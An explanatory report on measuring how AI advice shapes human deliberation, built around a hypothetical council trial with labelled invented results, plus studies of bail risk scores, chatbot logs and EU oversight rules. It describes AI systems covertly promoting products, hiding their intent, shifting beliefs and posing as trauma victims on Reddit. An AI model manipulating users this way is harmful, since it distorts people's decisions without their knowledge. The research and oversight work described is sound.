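Officers in this trial know they are talking to an AI, and its arguments are honest. They don't know that its preference is arbitrary, and they would probably want to know this before taking its advice. The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) treats withholding information about a study's aims or process as a type of deception.

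Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* quotes the American Psychological Association's standards, which allow deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

It is uncertain whether an honest alternative would work. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them reduced the AI's effect on their belief in a conspiracy theory by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. The share who chose a promoted book was 61.2% without a warning and 55.5%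 with a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

Neither difference is statistically significant, but neither study rules out an effect of disclosure. Given the standard errors in the e-book experiment, the warning could have lowered the figure by as much as about 12 points. Disclosure also changes what the trial measures. An officer who knows that a coin flip set the AI's preference has good reason to ignore that preference and consider only the arguments, whereas people who use an ordinary chatbot don't get that information.

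A reasonable compromise is to tell officers in advance that any help they receive may favour one option and that they will learn some details only at the end. Other studies have used similar wording. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) told participants in its consent form that the researchers would not describe every detail up front, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) told participants that they might see persuasive information.

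Advance agreement can also matter legally. The US research rules, as published by the Social Security Administration, include an exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, but it covers deception only if participants agree beforehand to being unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it.

The warning may make officers more careful than they would be at work, which would help the AI pass. A pilot could randomly assign some officers to full disclosure. If the lean had nearly the same effect on them as on the other officers, and the interval was narrow enough to show this, the researchers would have no good reason to conceal anything.

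Oregon State University also says researchers shouldn't deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. The trial's researchers can describe the whole design to a separate group of officers and ask whether they would agree to take part. If many say no, the trial should not go ahead in this form.

An experiment on Reddit had none of these protections. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in a debating forum without telling its users. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators complained, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. In the council trial, officers would volunteer and the road would be fictional, so a coin flip would not influence which scheme a real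 village got.

The two-week delay before debriefing is harder to justify. Telling officers about the lean after the first session could affect their work in the second, and they might tell colleagues who hadn't taken part yet. But Lyu and colleagues found that the AI's influence can last that long. On two measures of moral inclination, their groups differed by 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations straight after the conversations, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. Running the trial one council at a time would let the researchers debrief everyone in a council together, without waiting for the whole trial to finish.

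People who drop out need the explanation too. *Tailored to you* (2026) sent everyone, including those who had completed only part of the study, a message describing their own experimental condition.

The debriefing also has to avoid replacing one bias with another. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below where it had started. That is a good outcome when the theory is false, but an officer who heard honest arguments for raising the road shouldn't leave the trial thinking that raising it is a bad idea, so the debriefing gives both cases equal space.

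### The invented results

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 1,400 officers complete both sessions.

| Measure (invented data) | No AI | Information sheet | AI leaning to A | AI leaning to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of options listed | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Recommended option A | 52% | 51% | 65% | 35% |
| Extra support for a scheme that keeps ambulance access | 22 points | 22 points | 27 points | 17 points |
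| Average score for the opposing case (0–10) | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Later unaided quality, relative to no AI (standard deviations) | 0 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Stood by their recommendation after debriefing | 91% | 90% | 83% | 85% |

**Options.** The pooled AI arms average 4.3 options, 0.3 more than the no-AI arm. The standard deviation is 1.6, so:

standard error = 1.6 × √(1/350 + 1/700) = 0.105

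95% interval = 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.105 = 0.1 to 0.5

The margin was a loss of 0.4 options, a quarter of a standard deviation. The whole interval is well above −0.4, so the AI preserves the number of options officers consider. The researchers would still have to check whether AI users all listed the same options.

**The recommendation.** Reversing the lean changes the share choosing A by 30 points:

standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35/350 + 0.35 × 0.65/350) = 0.036

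95% interval = 30 ± 7 = 23 to 37 points

This is far outside the 10-point limit, so an arbitrary lean moves decisions. Comparing each lean with the no-AI arm also gives its separate effect, which the published assigned-lean trial couldn't measure. The lean towards A raises A's share by 13 points (interval 6 to 20), and the lean towards B lowers it by 17 (10 to 24).

Half of the officers gave an answer before the advice. In the AI arms, 175 of them initially chose the option that the AI then opposed, and 49 of those (28%) switched. In the no-AI arm, 8% changed their answer after a second look, so the AI accounts for about 20 percentage points of the switching.

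The gap between the leans was 24 points among officers who had to answer first and 36 among those who didn't. Answering first may have protected officers' own deliberation, but the interval for the 12-point difference runs from about −2 to 26, so the trial can't establish whether it did.

**Reasons.** Without AI, officers were 22 points more likely to fund a scheme if it kept the road open to ambulances. The lean towards A raised this weight by 5 points and the lean towards B lowered it by 5. If each estimate has a margin of error of 6 points, the intervals are −1 to 11 and −11 to 1, and each extends just past the registered limit of 10 points in either direction. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the AI preserved this weight. We can tell that the weight depended on the direction of the lean, because the 10-point gap between the two leans has an interval of 4 to 16, which excludes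 zero.

Officers who had used the AI also wrote weaker cases for the option they rejected, scoring 0.6 points lower on average than officers without AI. With a standard deviation of 2, the confidence interval is −0.9 to −0.3. The whole interval is below zero, so the AI reduced this ability, but the reduction may be smaller than the 0.5-point margin the researchers had decided would matter.

Two weeks later, the AI users' unaided work was 0.05 standard deviations worse than the no-AI group's, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.08. The whole interval is above the margin of −0.25, so the AI passes. But 15 minutes with an AI is unlikely to erode anyone's professional skill, so this result is very little evidence about officers who use one every day for a year.

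After debriefing, AI users were 7 points less likely to stand by their recommendation (interval −11 to −3). In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues let people swap their book for $1, then repeated the offer after revealing which books the chatbot had promoted. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a non-significant 1.2 points among people who had used ordinary search. Most people in both experiments kept their choice, but this is weak evidence that they reasoned well the first time, because they may just have wanted to be consistent.

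### The verdict

| Component (invented data) | 95% interval for the change | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | +0.1 to +0.5 | −0.4 | Preserved |
| Recommendation unaffected by an arbitrary lean | 23 to 37 points | ±10 points | Not preserved |
| Weight given to ambulance access | −1 to +11 points (A); −11 to +1 (B) | ±10 points | Undecided |
| Arguing for the rejected option | −0.9 to −0.3 | −0.5 | Reduced, possibly by less than the margin |
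| Unaided quality two weeks later | −0.18 to +0.08 standard deviations | −0.25 | Preserved |
| Rejecting wrong advice | – | – | Not tested |

The developer could truthfully advertise that officers who use the AI consider more options and later work just as well without it. But the council couldn't say that the AI preserves deliberation, because about three recommendations in ten depend on which option the AI favours.

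The council wants to know how its officers weigh ambulances against homes, but their recommendations now partly reflect a setting in the software. This is a problem even though both schemes are defensible and no officer made a bad choice. If every council used the same AI with the same setting, many more villages might get raised roads without anyone having decided that emergency access matters more.

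The trial can't test whether officers reject wrong advice, because neither option is wrong.

### What the information sheet adds

Officers with the sheet listed 4.4 options, 0.1 more than AI users, and the interval for that difference includes zero. The apparent increase in options from using the AI could therefore come entirely from the facts it supplies. A council that only wanted its officers to consider more options could give them the sheet instead.

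The sheet also helps explain the weaker opposing cases. Officers who read it scored 5.8, slightly above the no-AI arm, while AI users averaged 5.0. Evidently, something about the AI makes people worse at arguing the other side, and it isn't the help with facts. Unlike the AI, the sheet covers both options equally and doesn't allow conversation. The sheet arm can't show which of these differences matters.

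A fifth arm with a balanced AI would help separate them, but balancing an AI is difficult. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, even the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support, so a balanced AI can't replace the no-AI arm.

### How the trial could go wrong

If the lean is too weak to affect anyone, a small gap between the AI arms proves little about how easily officers are led. Asking officers whether they noticed the lean is a poor check. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 14.6% of people reported any bias, yet 40.7% chose a promoted book, about twice the share expected by chance. Readers who see many conversations from both arms can better judge whether the lean is there.

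An AI's lean can look harmless when most people already share it (a ceiling effect). On topics that conservatives tend to support, Fisher and colleagues found that the conservative model had no significant effect on Republicans, probably because most of them already agreed with it, but the liberal model did shift their views. If 90% of unaided officers preferred raising the road (option A), an AI leaning toward A could increase that share by at most 10 percentage points.

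Unequal dropout is most likely to occur between the two sessions. Suppose 10% of AI users don't return but everyone in the no-AI arm does, and the AI users who return score 0.05 standard deviations below the no-AI average. The AI would still pass unless the missing officers would have averaged about 0.75 standard deviations below the no-AI average. That shortfall is large but possible, so the researchers should report it. A similar calculation in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) was more reassuring, because the missing answers would have had to average 5.65 on a five-point scale to reverse the result.

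Officers who withdraw their data after debriefing count as dropouts too. No participants in the study by Fisher and colleagues did so, but officers might when they learn that a coin flip influenced their professional advice.

| Failure | Sign in the data | Effect on the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret AI use | Recordings show other AI tools, or unaided answers repeat the AI's typical phrases and options | Differences shrink, so losses look smaller | Supervise both sessions and report use by arm |
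| Lean too weak to notice | Blind readers can't tell which option the AI favours | The gap between leans is small whether or not officers are easily led | Strengthen the lean and repeat the pilot |
| Ceiling effects | Nearly all unaided officers choose the same option, or many scores are at the maximum | One lean seems to do nothing, or gains disappear | Revise the case until unaided officers split fairly evenly |
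| Unequal dropout | Return rates differ between arms, or the officers who return differ in experience or practice-case scores | Later quality can look better or worse than it is | Report how badly the missing officers would have to score to change the verdict |
| Coders who can guess the arm | In a sample with equal numbers from the AI and no-AI arms, coders guess the arm correctly much more than half the time | Scores may reflect coders' opinions of AI | Reduce answers to plain lists of points and have new coders score them |

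## Measuring the effect in deployed systems

If the council buys the AI, it will need a no-AI baseline in everyday work to find out how years of real use affect its officers. That baseline is usually lost when everyone gets the system.

### Four ways to keep a baseline

| Design | What researchers randomise | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | Whether the person sees the advice on each decision | Courts | Habits learned from AI cases affect the others |
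| Staggered introduction | The order in which offices get the AI | Clinics | The baseline ends when the last office gets it |
| AI-free periods | The days or weeks when the AI is off | Clinics that already use AI | No comparison with people who never had it |
| Encouragement | Who gets a reminder or an offer to use the AI | Consumer chatbots | Needs very large samples |

Case-by-case randomisation suits courts because each hearing is a separate decision, and a judge who doesn't see the advice can follow the usual procedure. It also works where the law requires a human to decide, since researchers randomise only what that person sees.

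Doctors in a clinic share software and pick up each other's habits, so it is often easier to randomise when each clinic gets the AI than to randomise individual doctors. New guidelines or a bad flu season affect both the clinics that have the AI and those still waiting, so they aren't mistaken for effects of the AI. But if the last clinic gets the system after a year, the comparison can't measure the effect of five years of use.

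A clinic that already uses AI everywhere can switch it off on random days, if this is safe for patients. This is a workplace version of the laboratory withdrawal test, and the clinic can repeat it for as long as it uses the system. Staff should learn about an AI-free day only when it starts, or they might postpone difficult cases, much as the developers METR studied withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

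The company behind a consumer chatbot can't stop people from using a rival product, but it can randomly send some of them a reminder that the chatbot can help with, say, job decisions. Suppose the reminder raises the share who consult any chatbot about such a decision from 40% to 55%, and the average number of options people consider falls by 0.06. Dividing by the gap in use, as with contamination, gives the effect on people who used a chatbot because of the reminder:

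−0.06 ÷ 0.15 = −0.4 options

The reminder must affect deliberation only by changing whether people use the chatbot, so it should mention the chatbot without giving advice on how to decide. The estimate will also be very imprecise, because the two groups' rates of use differ by only 15 percentage points. A trial that would need 337 people per arm if everyone followed their assignment needs 337 ÷ 0.15², or about 15,000 per arm. The company has to survey both groups, because its logs contain nothing about people who decided without the chatbot.

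### When AI cases affect the others

Case-by-case trials are open to the same carry-over as other within-person designs. A doctor might learn from the AI to consider a rare disease, or get out of the habit of looking for alternatives. Imagine a trial that randomly gives the AI to some clinics and, within those clinics, randomly shows its advice for half of the patients:

| Patients | Average number of treatments the doctor considers |
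|---|---|
| In clinics without the AI | 4.0 |
| In clinics with the AI, advice hidden | 3.4 |
| In clinics with the AI, advice shown | 3.0 |

Comparing patients within the AI clinics gives an effect of −0.4. The full effect is −1.0, because working with the AI has also reduced the number of treatments doctors consider when they can't see its advice. Like contamination, this spillover makes a loss look smaller than it is. Comparisons with AI-free days have the same problem. Researchers can detect the spillover only by comparing with clinics that don't have the AI, so a study of deliberation should include some if possible.

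### A trial in a Wisconsin court

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed a method for analysing case-by-case trials and applied it to one in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner decides whether the person can be released on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must first pay cash bail. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation.

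From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the scores and recommendation in a random half of hearings. It is hard to judge whether this improved their decisions because nobody finds out whether a person kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. In Dane County it applies to everyone who got cash bail, including those who paid and went free, because nobody can observe what they would have done on a signature bond.

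A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake, taking new crimes as the outcome. One is to grant a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, which researchers can count. The other is to set bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond, which they can't count. Here are invented results for 100 people in each arm:

| Decision and outcome | Score hidden | Score shown |
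|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 55 | 58 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 20 | 21 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 21 |

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so about the same number in each would have committed no crime on a signature bond. If that number is 70, then 15 people got unnecessary bail when the score was hidden (70 − 55) and 12 when it was shown (70 − 58). If it is 65, the figures are 10 and 7. The difference is three in both cases, so researchers can calculate it without knowing either total:

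change in unnecessary bail = 55 − 58 = −3

In this example, showing the score spares three people unnecessary bail but leads to one more release followed by a crime. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If c is the cost of unnecessary bail relative to the cost of wrongly releasing someone, then:

change in total cost = 1 − 3c

The score helps if c is more than a third. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can show which values of c would favour using the AI, so it doesn't require everyone to agree on the costs.

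The method assumes that the score affects what defendants do only through the commissioner's decision, and that seeing it in one case doesn't influence decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible. That may not be enough, since a commissioner who sees hundreds of scores could learn roughly what the algorithm would recommend in cases where no score is shown.

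### What the risk score changed

Their analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. These percentages come from the case counts they report:

| Share of people who got cash bail | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Algorithm recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation made commissioners 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). This changed who got bail, although commissioners set bail about equally often in both arms.

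It did not detectably improve decisions. Neither kind of mistake changed significantly, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but they didn't test whether the differences fell within a set margin, so they haven't shown that decisions were equally good in both arms.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all people in the arm with scores and 27% in the arm without them were linked to new criminal activity before their cases ended. The arms also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

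Danser and colleagues suggest that the algorithm predicted risk poorly and that bail rarely prevents misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method doesn't make this distinction. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended on bail. Accounting for what people would do under each decision requires stronger assumptions.

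Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. No arm tested this, and the outcome is unknown whenever the algorithm would have released someone for whom the commissioner set bail. They calculated a range for the difference in mistakes by considering every possible outcome for those people. The algorithm recommended bail in 36% of cases, and following it every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than leaving the decisions to commissioners. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher than the commissioners, though it is much less capable than today's models.

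In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would provide scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. This ended the county's no-AI baseline long before the final results, which Danser and colleagues summarized in a report dated four years later. The county could have kept a baseline by continuing to hide the score in a random 10% of cases. An uneven split requires more decisions, but not prohibitively many. For a margin of 0.25 standard deviations, it takes about 1,870 independent decisions, 187 of them without the AI, instead of 674 split evenly.

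### How the commissioners reasoned

The trial measured what commissioners decided and what defendants did next, but it did not measure deliberation. Associated Press (2019) describes the hearing of a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving violence against his fiancée, and a missed court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

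If Asmus would have granted the bond anyway, the score did not change his decision, and the trial's data would contain no sign of its role. The score may still have ended his deliberation early by giving him a reason to stop weighing the man's record, or it may have confirmed a view he had already thought through. The remark also shows that defendants could hear about the recommendation. If knowing about it changed how they behaved after release, the method's assumption about outcomes would fail.

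Researchers could learn more from the same kind of trial by coding transcripts of the hearings. They could count the release conditions commissioners consider and the facts they mention, with and without the score. They could also estimate how much weight commissioners give each reason, for example by testing whether a past missed court date affects decisions more when the score is visible. The algorithm also uses missed court dates, so the analysis would have to include the algorithm's recommendation as a separate variable.

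In Dane County, the lawyers saw the score whenever the commissioner did. If commissioners considered different facts in those hearings, that might be because the lawyers argued differently. A court that wants to isolate the effect on the commissioner would need some hearings in which only the commissioner sees the score.

### What conversation logs can tell us

Most chatbot companies have no comparable trial, but they have records of millions of conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used a small Claude model to filter out irrelevant chats and a larger one to rate the rest. In a validation test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "mild" would count as close enough to "moderate".

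The potential for harm varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these rates a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

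The logs record part of the potential outcome with AI, Y(AI), for people who chose to use it, but not what would have happened without it, Y(no AI). Someone who sends a partner an apology written by Claude might otherwise have sent one written by a friend, or might have written a worse one alone. A high rate of such cases in the logs therefore doesn't mean that the AI has a large effect.

Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. In conversations that users rated, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started leaving ratings.

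The logs are still useful for deciding what to test. Researchers could expect about 80 of every 1,000 conversations about relationships to have moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with fewer than ten of every 1,000 about software. Where users handed over decisions or actions, the most common pattern was an AI writing complete messages or scripts for them. A trial could therefore recruit people who are about to send a difficult message and randomly assign them to write it alone, have an AI write it, or have an AI ask what they want to say before they write it themselves. Asking everyone a week later whether they stand by the message would show how much of the regret is due to the AI.

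Sharma and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials, as well as interviews and studies that follow users across several conversations.

### What tests of the model can tell us

*HumanAgencyBench* tests 25 AI models on messages from simulated users instead of real people. A language model wrote 500 messages for each of six behaviours. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the responses, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

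| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money or another ordinary benefit | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
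| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

Results varied widely between companies. When asked to make a major decision, Anthropic's models averaged 60% and xAI's 18%, but Anthropic's did worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the ranking may be out of date.

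The scoring seems reasonably consistent. On 900 responses that 468 people also rated, o3's scores agreed more closely with the average human rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual people's ratings agreed with the average of the others (0.32). The low agreement between people suggests they have different ideas of what supporting someone's agency involves.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark scores the AI's reply and doesn't measure what the user does after reading it. A model is rewarded for refusing to choose between a user's two job offers, whether the user then thinks harder, tosses a coin or asks a different chatbot. Each test is also a single message and reply, so the benchmark misses influence that builds up over a long conversation.

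Researchers can use such a benchmark to choose which AI behaviours to compare in a trial. For example, they could compare a no-AI group with two groups using versions of an assistant that differ mainly in whether they recommend a decision, and count the options people in each group consider.

The benchmark can also show when an old trial no longer applies. Three of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. If a trial had found the older models harmless to lonely users, a drop that large would be a good reason to repeat the trial. The benchmark takes far less time to run than a trial, so a company could run it before every update.

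### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in courts, hiring and medicine but generally not consumer chatbots. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people overseeing a system should be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system if necessary. They should also stay aware of their own tendency towards automation bias and decide when not to use the output. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

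The Act doesn't specify how to test whether overseers can do these things. It leaves such details largely to technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes a draft on human oversight that contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that sell or deploy AI in any sector. The page doesn't mention a test of how well overseers perform. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical recommendations on oversight to use until the standards are approved.

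Several measures in use elsewhere could fill the gap:

| What overseers should be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Resist automation bias | Compare accuracy when the AI is wrong with accuracy when people have no AI |
| Understand the system's limits | Check whether they follow the AI more often on the kinds of case it handles well |
| Override the output | Count how often people who were right at first keep their answer after wrong advice |
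| Stop the system | Introduce a fault during a simulation and time how long they take to halt it |

The wording of the duty on automation bias matters because people can be aware of the bias without resisting it. If a provider gave overseers a training course and a quiz, they might all pass and still be swayed by the system's errors. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT's errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had been trained.

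Under the Act, authorities presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. If the final standard requires only training and warnings, a provider could be presumed to meet them without anyone checking whether overseers catch the AI's mistakes.
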